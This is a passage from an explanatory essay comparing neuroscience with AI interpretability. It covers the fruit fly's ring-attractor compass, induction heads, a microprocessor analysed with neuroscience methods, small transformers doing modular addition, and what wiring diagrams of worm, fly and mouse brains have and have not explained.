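The theory made testable predictions: there should be only one bump at a time, and it should persist in darkness, slide through neighbouring positions as the animal turns, and drift slowly when nothing corrects it. But researchers could not test the wiring in rats, whose heading cells are scattered across several brain areas. The Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017) reported that there was still no definitive evidence of where in the rat brain a ring attractor might be.

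### Watching the bump and moving it

Fruit flies have a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the brain called the ellipsoid body. In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) recorded the activity of neurons now known as compass neurons. Each neuron's input branches fill one wedge of the doughnut. The flies' compass neurons made a protein that glows when the cells are active. With its head fixed under a microscope, each fly walked on a floating ball while a surrounding screen turned as the fly turned.

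A bump of activity moved around the ellipsoid body as the fly changed direction. There was still only one bump, of about the same width, when the screen showed a complicated scene, so the neurons were tracking the fly's orientation rather than forming an image of its surroundings. In darkness the bump still followed the fly's turns, but with growing error. When the fly stood still in the dark, the bump sometimes stayed in place for more than 30 seconds, roughly a hundred times longer than the slow fading of the glow could explain. Theorists had drawn the ring as a diagram, and the fly's cells are physically arranged in a circle.

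These observations were consistent with a ring attractor but did not establish one. Nobody yet knew how the compass neurons influenced one another. Seelig and Jayaraman pointed out that properties of individual cells might explain the persistence. The neurons could also have been representing a heading that another circuit had computed.

Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, therefore changed the activity directly. They used flies whose compass neurons responded to light, and shone a laser on one part of the ring to create an artificial bump. The natural bump faded away. After the laser went off, the artificial bump settled at a normal strength and stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away. When the team stimulated two places at once, enough light at one could always suppress the activity at the other. These results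 showed that the neurons compete and belong to the circuit that stores the heading.

Kim and colleagues also used the theory to test alternatives. In a simple winner-take-all network, where the strongest neuron silences the others, a bump should sometimes vanish and reappear far away, but the artificial bumps drifted through neighbouring positions. The team then compared two kinds of ring. In one, which resembles the 1995 model of orientation tuning from Rani Ben-Yishai's group, connection strength varies smoothly around the whole circle. In the other, neurons excite only close neighbours and inhibition is spread evenly. In the first kind, a bump should need a stronger push to jump 180 degrees than to jump 90. The team measured no significant difference, which favoured the second.

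Another paper from 2017, *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, identified neurons that move the bump when the fly turns. Each group of these neurons receives signals from the compass neurons and sends them back to the ring slightly to one side, so the more active group moves the bump in its direction. Skaggs and colleagues had proposed a similar scheme in 1995.

### The wiring

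Kakaria and de Bivort published an early test of the anatomy in *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (2017). They simulated the circuit using light-microscope images, which show the regions each type of neuron reaches but not its individual synapses. The simulation produced a bump even though they hadn't adjusted the wiring to make it a ring. From 2020 onwards, electron-microscope maps that preceded the whole-brain fly connectome showed the synapses themselves. According to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (2024), the structure and the measured influences between neurons both match a ring attractor. In mammals, researchers still had not been able to measure the connections between heading cells.

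The wiring was consistent with the central idea but called some assumptions into question. Classic models used so many neurons that a bump could rest at practically any angle, and theorists expected a small network to hold only a few fixed headings. The fly's ring is small, yet it holds headings surprisingly smoothly. The 2024 paper showed mathematically that a few neurons can do this if their connections are finely tuned, though such a network is more sensitive to noise.

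Knowing that a circuit is a ring attractor is also not enough to predict how well it will perform, because performance depends on the details of its wiring. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, modelled the same circuit in flies and locusts. Both versions worked as ring attractors, but the fly's responded faster to turns and the locust's tolerated more noise.

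### How long each explanation took

Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in 2021, and the ablations in small models appeared in March 2022. For the fly, about 22 years passed between the models of the mid-1990s and the artificial bumps of 2017. By this measure, interpretability was more than twenty times faster.

The gap is much smaller if we start timing the fly research when researchers first saw the circuit. Seelig and Jayaraman published their images in 2015, and Kim and colleagues overwrote the bump two years later. It took three years for anyone to properly separate induction heads from function-vector heads, and we still don't know how much in-context learning induction heads explain. Interpretability researchers tested the small mechanism almost at once, but they took about as long as the fly researchers to test the larger claim about in-context learning.

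The history of the fly research is also some of the best evidence that access matters, and it comes from neuroscience itself. The theory went two decades without confirmation, then passed its main tests in about two years. Much of the change was in the equipment. The glowing protein used in these experiments dates from 2013 and the light-sensitive one from 2014. Together they let researchers record and alter the activity of a whole population of neurons, a small-scale version of what anyone can do with a network's activations. In rats, where researchers cannot do this so completely, the same theory still has no confirmed circuit. The comparison is imperfect because a fly's brain is also far smaller and its compass neurons conveniently form a circle.

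### The strength of the evidence

The narrow claim that induction heads continue repeated text has stronger evidence than any available for the fly. Researchers derived the algorithm from the weights of small models, and in many models they found that copying failed when they removed the heads. Kim and colleagues had to infer effective connections between neurons from how a bump of neural activity moved, and synaptic data later confirmed the connections.

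The evidence in the fly work was stronger than the evidence for the broad claim about large models. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues could show mainly that induction heads and in-context learning appeared together in those models, whereas Kim and colleagues had replaced the neural activity they were studying. The fly researchers had also made a narrower claim. They described how a few dozen neurons store one quantity, and did not say that ring attractors explain most of navigation.

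The fly evidence also had a gap, because the artificial bump changed the state of the circuit but had little effect on the fly's behaviour. *Coordination through Inhibition* (2021) helped to fill this gap by disrupting either the part of the circuit that stabilises the bump or the part that moves it. Freely moving flies then failed a memory task in different ways, depending on which part was disrupted.

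### Theory first or access first

Because the theory came first, fly researchers knew what to measure. They could list the features of a ring attractor before they had a wiring diagram, and they could work out from the competing models which experiment would distinguish between them. They also knew from the start what the circuit was for, because people had proposed ring attractors to explain a known ability.

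Elhage and colleagues had no such model to test. They found an algorithm in the weights and then had to ask what it contributed to the whole network. Their account of the algorithm has needed little correction. Most of the later revision concerns the heads' role, and the evidence for that role came from a measure of in-context learning that turned out to track copying much more closely than few-shot learning. A theory of few-shot learning might have exposed the difference earlier, but nobody had a good one. Theorists are only now working out even how induction heads form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training a simplified transformer moves its weights within only 19 dimensions, and found that three of those explain how the head emerges.

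With curve detectors, access mostly helped researchers check an idea they could have borrowed from biology. Induction heads are a stronger case for access because researchers got the idea itself from reading the weights. Neuroscientists in the 1990s could not have discovered the fly's compass this way. They had to guess the mechanism first and then wait for the tools to test it.

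## A microprocessor and small transformers: full access tested on simple systems

Work on the fly's compass sped up once researchers could record and alter a whole population of cells. They still could not observe the fly's entire brain, so the case does not show whether complete access would be enough. Researchers have tested that on systems simple enough to observe in full. They learned little about a computer chip using standard neuroscience methods, but were able to explain a small transformer in detail using methods designed for neural networks.

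### A chip treated as a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, as if it were an animal's brain. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A simulation built from that map gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and it runs the original software. Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulator ran about ten seconds of each game starting up, with nobody playing.

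Engineers already know how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, passes numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that does arithmetic, and saves the result. Each of these parts consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether someone using the methods of neuroscience would arrive at this description.

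They began with lesions, jamming each transistor in the "on" state, one at a time, and checking whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Jamming had no effect for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 186 were necessary for only one game. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that aren't specific to any game, but a careless researcher could have concluded from these results that some were specific to Donkey Kong.

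Next, Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse. They plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as a physiologist plots a V1 cell's firing rate against the angle of an edge. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but Jonas and Kording knew that the five they chose as examples had no direct role in setting the pixel's brightness.

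The other methods also found patterns like those in brains. Pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, but a model that treated 64 of them as independent was very bad at predicting how many would switch together. Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms like brain waves, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future activity, correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of arithmetic. In Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. An algorithm that sorted transistors by their connections found several types, though the chip has only one physical type. When Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components, some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that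 switches between reading and writing memory. Finding those signals explains little about how the chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording concluded that more data would not have helped, since they already had all of it. A simulation based on the wiring map predicts the chip's activity perfectly, but no known method could turn the map into an account of what the parts do. *Multilevel Interpretability* makes a similar point about the worm *C. elegans*, whose wiring diagram did not by itself explain its behaviour. Jonas and Kording thought that better experiments and better theory would have helped. For instance, they could have made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation, and if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) attributes the failure to this missing theory and argues that AI interpretability is repeating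 the mistake.

### Is a chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording acknowledged that a brain is not a processor, but saw little reason to expect their methods to work better on brains. A neuroscientist's essay, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, gives one. Engineers design each level of a computer so that people working on the other levels can ignore its details. A game programmer doesn't think about transistors, so there is no reason for a single transistor to track anything in the game. Learning in a brain or an artificial network adjusts individual connections according to how well the whole system performs, which ties the parts more closely to the outside world. Neuroscientists have found cells that respond to one particular actress and have erased specific memories in animals. The essay argues that interpretability researchers also find far more meaningful units in networks than anyone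 finds in a chip.

This is a good reason not to assume that tuning curves and lesions are as misleading in brains as they were in the chip. But it does not show that they are adequate explanations, and the essay acknowledges that neither field can yet thoroughly explain how a brain or a language model produces its behaviour.

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposed trained networks as a better test of neuroscience's methods than a microprocessor. Their units are closer to nerve cells than transistors are, and nobody knows in advance how a trained network works. Lindsay saw this as an advantage, because researchers who already know the answer may credit a method with a discovery that their own knowledge guided. Without a known answer, researchers can still check an explanation by using it to predict the results of new experiments.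 She expected such work to show that analysis tools, as well as recording technology, had held neuroscience back.

The chip study also made little use of its access. Jonas and Kording could have run any program on the simulated chip, but they kept to three games because neuroscientists cannot isolate a single computation in an animal. They showed that perfect data is not enough to make methods developed for patchy data work. The best evidence on whether methods designed for full access would do better comes from small transformers.

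### A network that adds by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. This is called modular addition, and it works like a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network had four attention heads and 512 neurons, and trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon gave the right answer for every pair in the training set but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

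The team found that the network places the numbers around circles and adds them by rotation. It mainly uses five circles, with frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On circle k, the number n is at an angle of 360 × k × n / 113 degrees.

For example, 50 + 80 = 130, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113. On circle 14, each step is about 44.6 degrees. After dropping full turns, 50 is at 70.1 degrees and 80 is at 328.1 degrees. These add up to 398.2 degrees, and dropping another full turn gives 38.2 degrees, the position of 17.

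The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, so it combines them using the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Here that gives 0.34 × 0.85 − 0.94 × (−0.53) ≈ 0.79, the cosine of 38.2 degrees. A matching identity gives the sine. The output layer then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum, so the right answer scores 1.

On a single circle, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. On circle 14, the number 25 is 3.2 degrees from the correct answer, 17, so it scores 0.998. On circle 35, the two are 172 degrees apart and 25 scores −0.99. If both circles count equally, 17 has a total of 2 and 25 has about 0.01. With five circles, the correct answer scores clearly higher than the others.

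Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation against the network's internals. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula using one frequency accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variance in activation. Replacing those activations with the formulas' values raised the network's error by only 3 per cent. The cosines predicted by the explanation accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output seriously worsened performance, while removing everything except those frequencies cut the error by 70 per cent. The chip lesions had shown only that certain transistors were necessary, whereas these ablations tested a specific account of what each part computed and confirmed its prediction of which parts the network could do without.

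The explanation also accounted for grokking. The team tracked the five frequencies during training and saw the rotation method begin to develop after about 1,400 passes. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped much later, as training removed the memorised answers. The team still could not predict when the jump would happen.

This network was much easier to explain than a brain or a language model. It had one task, the researchers could try every input, and mathematicians had worked out the relevant theory long ago. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows how much the theory matters. Networks trained on modular multiplication had been hard to explain because, under the analysis that works for addition, they seemed to use every frequency at once. The paper reanalysed them by writing each number as a power of a fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which leaves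 a remainder of 1. Multiplying numbers then means adding exponents, which the networks also turned out to do by rotation. Researchers already had full access to such networks but lacked the right mathematical description.

### One algorithm or several

Within months of the explanation's publication, Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that similar networks can add in another way (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023). They trained networks to add modulo 59. One with ordinary attention used the method that Nanda's team had found, which Zhong's team called the clock. Another, whose attention was fixed to weight every token equally, averaged the two numbers' positions on the circle, and the direction of the midpoint from the centre gave the sum. They called this method the pizza, because the possible answers divide the inside of the circle into slices.

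The pizza method can be tested because it should work poorly when two numbers sit on opposite sides of the circle. Their midpoint is then near the centre and gives little indication of direction. The second network's scores for the correct answer fell for such pairs. When Zhong and colleagues left the network only one circle to work with, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variance in its scores, against about 75 per cent for the clock formula. Which method a network learned depended on its width and how much it relied on attention, and many networks learned neither. Of the transformers in these experiments that solved the task perfectly, only about a third of those with one layer arranged the numbers in circles, and no more than 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did.

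McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) have since argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm. They propose that in both cases each neuron narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and the overlap between groups identifies the right one, as circles 14 and 35 did in the example above. Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained matched this prediction. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of circuits by studying all the neurons for each circle as a group, and found equivalent geometry in networks with fixed and with trainable attention.

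Part of this disagreement is about how much detail an algorithm includes, since two programs can follow the same plan through different steps. McCracken and colleagues recount a related but more basic dispute, in which one team explained how networks learn to combine permutations (reorderings of a list), and a second team trained networks under identical conditions and found a different algorithm. Access made it easy to challenge these explanations, often within a year or two, but it has not led researchers to agree on a single explanation, even for networks this small.

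### Checking explanations with proofs

Language models can now try to read weights too. In a report by Takehi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked out from a small network's weights which game it had learned to play. It also raised another model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent by editing 0.016 per cent of its weights. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of several small image networks, but no tools and no way to run the networks. Claude worked out that one network had trained for only about three steps, but it decided that networks trained on pictures of fast food had learned CIFAR-10, a well-known set of pictures of animals and vehicles. When Ahmed changed the order of a real CIFAR-10 network's outputs, Claude still separated the animals from the vehicles, but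 misnamed every pair of classes that it interpreted. Ahmed saw no sign that it had traced the computation through the middle layers. Most of the tests were run only once, and they do not refute the results of Takehi and colleagues. But they show that a plausible reading of the weights can come from familiarity with common datasets.

A proof gives a stricter check. Anyone can prove how accurate the addition network is by running all 12,769 pairs, which takes no understanding. A good explanation should make a shorter proof possible, because it shows which inputs the network treats alike. In "Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Each proof guaranteed a minimum accuracy, so they could score an explanation by how short a proof it allowed and how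 close the guaranteed accuracy came to the real one. More faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was small, patternless errors in the weights. These hardly affect the network in practice, but a short proof has to allow for the worst case, and the allowances add up.

Chun Hei Yip and colleagues then applied the approach to modular addition. Earlier explanations had described what the layer of neurons produced without fully explaining how. Yip's team found that in pizza networks the neurons approximate an integral, each contributing the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. This let them try to bound the layer's error without running every input. Neuroscientists have no comparable measure, because they would need an exact description of the circuit to prove anything about it. But so far the proofs cover only toy networks.

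### Training networks to be readable

Researchers can also train a network differently to make it easier to understand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, class this as interpretability by design. One method they list is weight-sparse training, which forces most of a network's weights to be zero. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested it in "Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" (November 2025). In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

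The team trained the models on computer code and gave them simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. They then removed every part that a task did not need. The remaining circuits were roughly one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

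Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. At a given size, making the weights sparser made a model less capable. Larger models improved the trade-off, but the team had not managed to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A readable circuit in a sparse model also doesn't show that an ordinary model does the task in the same way, though the team reported early work on linking the two. Even so, neuroscientists can't do anything similar. They can interfere with an animal's development, but they can't raise one whose brain does the same job with a thousandth of the usual connections.

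### What an ablation shows

Most researchers have to work with systems that nobody trained to be readable, and much of their work still relies on switching parts off. Hu and colleagues argue that researchers need explicit rules for what they may infer from such experiments, and that they should treat the choice of unit, whether a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis to test. The supposed Donkey Kong transistors, like the zebra finch's song region, show that an effect on behaviour does not reveal a part's function. Stimulating or silencing face-selective cells in the brain established that they contribute to the perception of faces, but not what they compute. In artificial networks, the result of replacing one activation with another can also depend on the replacement and the measure of success.

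Another rule is to test how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues give the example of a 2016 experiment on a region of the mouse brain that prepares movements and has a copy in each hemisphere. When experimenters briefly silenced one copy, its preparatory activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before it was time to move. Silencing only one side would not have shown that each copy could preserve the plan and restore it in the other.

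Full access makes experiments like this easy to run, but researchers still have to choose among them. The 6502 has about 6 million pairs of transistors and 7 billion groups of three, and even a small language model has far more parts than the chip. Researchers can ablate every part separately, but they need a hypothesis about how the parts work together to decide which combinations to try.

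## What happened when neuroscience obtained complete wiring diagrams

A connectome, or wiring diagram, gives neuroscientists part of what weights give interpretability researchers, without changing the animal they study. Scientists published one for a worm in 1986, for the brain of an adult fruit fly in 2024 and for a small piece of mouse cortex in 2025. If the lack of connectomes is what has held neuroscience back, research on each animal should have sped up soon after its connectome appeared.

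### The worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers can find the same ones in every individual. Mapping them took a decade. Researchers traced the neurons with felt-tip pens on printed electron-microscope images, as Kyllmann and Keesey recount in the review *Connectomes* (2026). Many people hailed the map as a blueprint for the flow of signals, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*. But models built on it bore little resemblance to the activity researchers later measured in living worms.

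The 1986 map was also incomplete. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) pointed to a major gap in the connections of the ventral cord, which earlier researchers had filled by assuming that some neurons were typical of others. The map helped researchers work out particular circuits, including some that link sensation to movement, but it did not show how strong most connections were or whether they excited or inhibited the next neuron.

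Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured the signals directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They bred worms whose neurons respond to light and also glow when active. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron with a brief laser pulse and recorded the others. Using 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. About 11 per cent of these effects were inhibitory. As far as the team knew, nobody had measured the worm's balance of excitation and inhibition in the 37 years since the map.

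Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to influence each other, but the team found many directly connected pairs in which no signal seemed to pass. Signals can also travel by indirect routes, so the researchers simulated the whole network, taking connection strengths from the map and signs from gene expression data. The simulation identified some of the strong responses, but across all pairs its predictions were worse than always guessing the average. Adjusting the strengths and signs to fit the measurements improved the match, but it was still poor.

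One reason is that neurons also communicate without synapses, by releasing chemicals that drift to other cells. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet stimulating it activated three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would stay quiet. In mutant worms that cannot release these chemicals normally, the responses shrank or disappeared. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only in this way. But the wiring predicted signals poorly in the mutants too, so drifting chemicals cannot be the whole explanation. The simulation's assumptions about how individual neurons behave may also be wrong.

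The atlas has its own limits. The worms were immobilised, and the genetic changes had made the strain sluggish. It crawled at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. The same pair of neurons could respond differently from one trial to the next, sometimes with the opposite sign. Stimulating neurons one at a time also reveals little about how they act together, and single ablations have the same problem.

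Still, the measured signals predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. The Transmitter also describes two later preprints that found ways to predict activity from the wiring. Modellers have had some success with parts of the network. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulated neurons that help the worm switch between crawling forwards and backwards. A larger simulation in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) grouped neurons differently from the signal atlas, although the two studies covered somewhat different neurons. The larger simulation still left out chemical signals that bypass synapses.

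### A simulated fly brain

The connectome of the adult fly's brain, published in October 2024, contains more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. Tracing that many neurons became feasible only when software could do much of the tracing, though people still had to check the results extensively. By then, fly researchers had strains in which they could use light to switch a single type of neuron on or off, so they could test predictions from the map almost at once.

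Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned the map into a working simulation in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. It has 127,400 neurons, all of which follow the same rule. The voltage v of each one changes as

T dv/dt = g − (v − v₀),

where v₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, T sets how quickly the voltage returns to rest, and g is the input from other neurons. Each impulse from a connected neuron raises or lowers g by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, and this effect fades within milliseconds. A neuron that reaches −45 millivolts fires and resets. The team took the other physical values from earlier work, leaving 0.275 as the only number they were free to adjust.

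They first studied feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest section of it. When the team activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 runs. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger the movement. All ten responded in the simulation, and eight activated MN9. The simulation did less well at identifying the neurons that feeding requires, finding three of the five known from experiments.

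The team then activated 106 types of neuron, both in the simulation and in live flies. Ten of the 11 types that the simulation predicted would lift the proboscis did so, as did four of the other 95. The simulation was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but always predicting "no" would have been right about 92. Its more impressive result was identifying ten of the 14 types that lifted the proboscis, with one false positive. Across all 164 predictions that the team could test, 91 per cent were correct, or 84 per cent excluding this screen.

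Some of the simulation's predictions were new. Researchers had thought that taste neurons known as Ir94e drew flies towards low concentrations of salt. The simulation predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding but, unlike bitter-sensing neurons, would not completely block the response to strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

Simulating the neurons' activity also revealed things that are easy to miss on the map. In the circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell, through 103 and 78 synapses respectively. The simulation predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, and recordings matched this prediction. A likely reason is that the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit the cell, but the team had not tested this explanation in flies.

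The simulation missed a neuron that probably promotes feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. Simulated neurons stay silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent one has no effect. The simulation was also wrong about a neuron that seems to depend on the kind of chemical signalling found in the worm.

### Wiring combined with a task

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used a different method in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. They built a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with connections taken from partial maps of the fly's visual system. The maps did not give the neurons' resting voltages, their response speeds or the strength of individual synapses. The team assumed that neurons of the same type share these values, which left 734 unknowns. Without the wiring, there would have been well over a million.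 They set the 734 values by gradient descent, training the network to detect motion in video clips.

The team trained the network without using any recordings from flies. They trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies. The typical prediction across these versions was correct about light or dark preference for all 32 cell types whose preference was known from experiments, and the single best version was right for 30. The networks also correctly identified T4 and T5 cells as the fly's main motion detectors. The wiring, with random values for the unknowns, was enough to predict light and dark preferences, but predicting responses to motion also required training.

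All 50 versions had the same wiring and had learned the same task, but they did not all work the same way, much as similar small transformers learned to add by either the clock or the pizza method. In some versions, a subtype of T4 cell preferred upward motion, as it does in real flies. In others it preferred downward motion or had no preference, and these versions performed only slightly worse. Where the preference was reversed, two types of input cell had also swapped their preferences for light and dark. But measuring one type of cell in a fly was enough to rule out the wrong versions.

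An older way to use a wiring diagram is to reason from it directly. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) predicted from connections alone that a group of cells in the fly's visual system detects the orientation of shapes. This reversed the approach of Hubel and Wiesel, who had inferred wiring from cells' responses. According to Kyllmann and Keesey, recordings published in 2025 confirmed the predicted function of one set of these cells, although knowing what cells respond to does not establish how the circuit produces the response.

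Those recordings came from *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function* (Currier and Clandinin, 2025), which compared measured visual responses in 91 types of fly neuron with predictions from the connectome. The predictions were accurate for orientation tuning but surprisingly poor for receptive field size. This broad comparison is a useful check on the literature, because people are more likely to write about a striking prediction that worked than about one that failed. Kyllmann and Keesey list many successes, but also note that in some areas, such as steering, the connectome has mostly explained results that researchers had already obtained by other means.

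### The walking circuit and the "uploaded" fly

Researchers have also mapped the fly's nerve cord, its equivalent of the spinal cord. Many animals can walk without input from the brain, so biologists had long supposed that a circuit in the cord generates the walking rhythm, but nobody had identified one in any animal. *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking* (Pugliese, Chou and colleagues, 2025) traced the rhythm to three neurons in a simulation of the nerve cord. John Tuthill, a senior member of the team, told The Transmitter in *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* that he had begun to doubt such circuits existed. The simulation also predicted that activating DNb08, a neuron nobody had tested, would drive rhythmic leg movements, and it did when the team tried it in flies.

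A more ambitious claim appeared in March 2026, when the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to groom itself and then eating. According to Carboncopies, a brain emulation group that disputes the claim, Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more modest result. The team connected the simulation by Shiu and colleagues and the visual network by Lappalainen and colleagues to an existing physics model of a fly's body.

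In this system, a few neurons pass commands from the brain to the body, and Eon Systems set by hand how strongly they affect movements such as turning. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, control the legs. Eon described the visual activity as somewhat "decorative" because it had little influence on what the simulated fly did.

Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues posted *The digital sphinx*, which connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body. They trained the link by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for doing what its designers want, and the simulated worm brain made the fly's body walk. Realistic walking is therefore poor evidence that a brain model is right, because the trained parts can produce it. Srinivas Turaga, a senior author of the visual network study, told The Transmitter in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions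 about connectome models* that even a random network connected in Eon's way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that Eon's model was not a full copy. In 2024, Shiu's team had run a control of this kind for feeding by shuffling the connections, but Eon's account includes none for the walking fly.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

Researchers recorded the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of a living mouse, then sliced and imaged a cubic millimetre of the same tissue to map its wiring. They can match recorded activity to connections for nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons, according to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* (2026), whereas the fly simulations had to rely on measurements from other animals. But the matched neurons make up less than 0.02 per cent of the mouse's 70 million or more, and many of their connections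 extend outside the cube.

*Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks* also reports that artificial networks whose starting weights reflected this wiring did better at decision-making tasks than networks without that constraint. The result suggests the wiring is useful but does not explain what the mouse's circuit computes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes other work that trained networks to predict the activity of mouse visual neurons without using the wiring.

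Activity alone may not reveal a circuit's mechanism. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (2026) trained simulations of mouse cortex to match recorded firing, both with and without a requirement that connection strengths follow the distribution measured in real tissue. The two versions matched the recorded peak firing rates about equally well, with similarity scores of 0.73 and 0.70, but their wiring differed. Excitatory cells in the upper layers connected preferentially to cells tuned to the same direction of motion when the requirement was imposed, and to cells tuned to different orientations when it was not. Having both wiring and activity from one animal should help researchers tell such possibilities apart.

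### What a connectome leaves out

A connectome supplies only part of the information needed to simulate a brain, whereas anyone with an artificial network's weights and code can run it exactly, because no signal travels outside its connections.

Synaptic strength is the easiest to estimate of the quantities missing from a wiring diagram. Liu and colleagues compared anatomy with electrical recordings in the fly's central brain and found that the density and location of synapses predict how strongly one neuron's impulse affects the next neuron. Simulations usually rely on just the number of synapses, which may not be proportional to their effect.

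A connection's sign, meaning whether it excites or inhibits the receiving cell, is harder to establish. This has become easier since 2021, when Olah pointed to signs as something a connectome would not show. Software can now predict from microscope images which transmitter a neuron releases, and the fly simulation relied on those predictions. But the same transmitter may excite one cell and inhibit another, depending on each cell's receptors, as glutamate does in flies. One sensory neuron in the worm has the machinery to inhibit its partner through glutamate, yet it excites the partner by releasing a different chemical.

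Maps of chemical synapses also tend to miss electrical connections, which pass current directly between cells. They don't show how readily each neuron fires, or how hunger, arousal and learning change a circuit. Making the map destroys the tissue, so researchers see each animal's wiring only once and can't track how it changes over time.

Lappalainen and colleagues used artificial networks to estimate how much the missing connection strengths matter. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then trained copies on the same task, giving them the same wiring diagram but not the strengths. When each network had only 10 per cent of its possible connections, the median correlation between a neuron's activity in the original and in the copy was 0.85. At 80 per cent it fell to 0.38. When they also supplied noisy estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 however dense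 the network was. Brains have sparse wiring, which is encouraging for this approach.

### How many neurons researchers need to record

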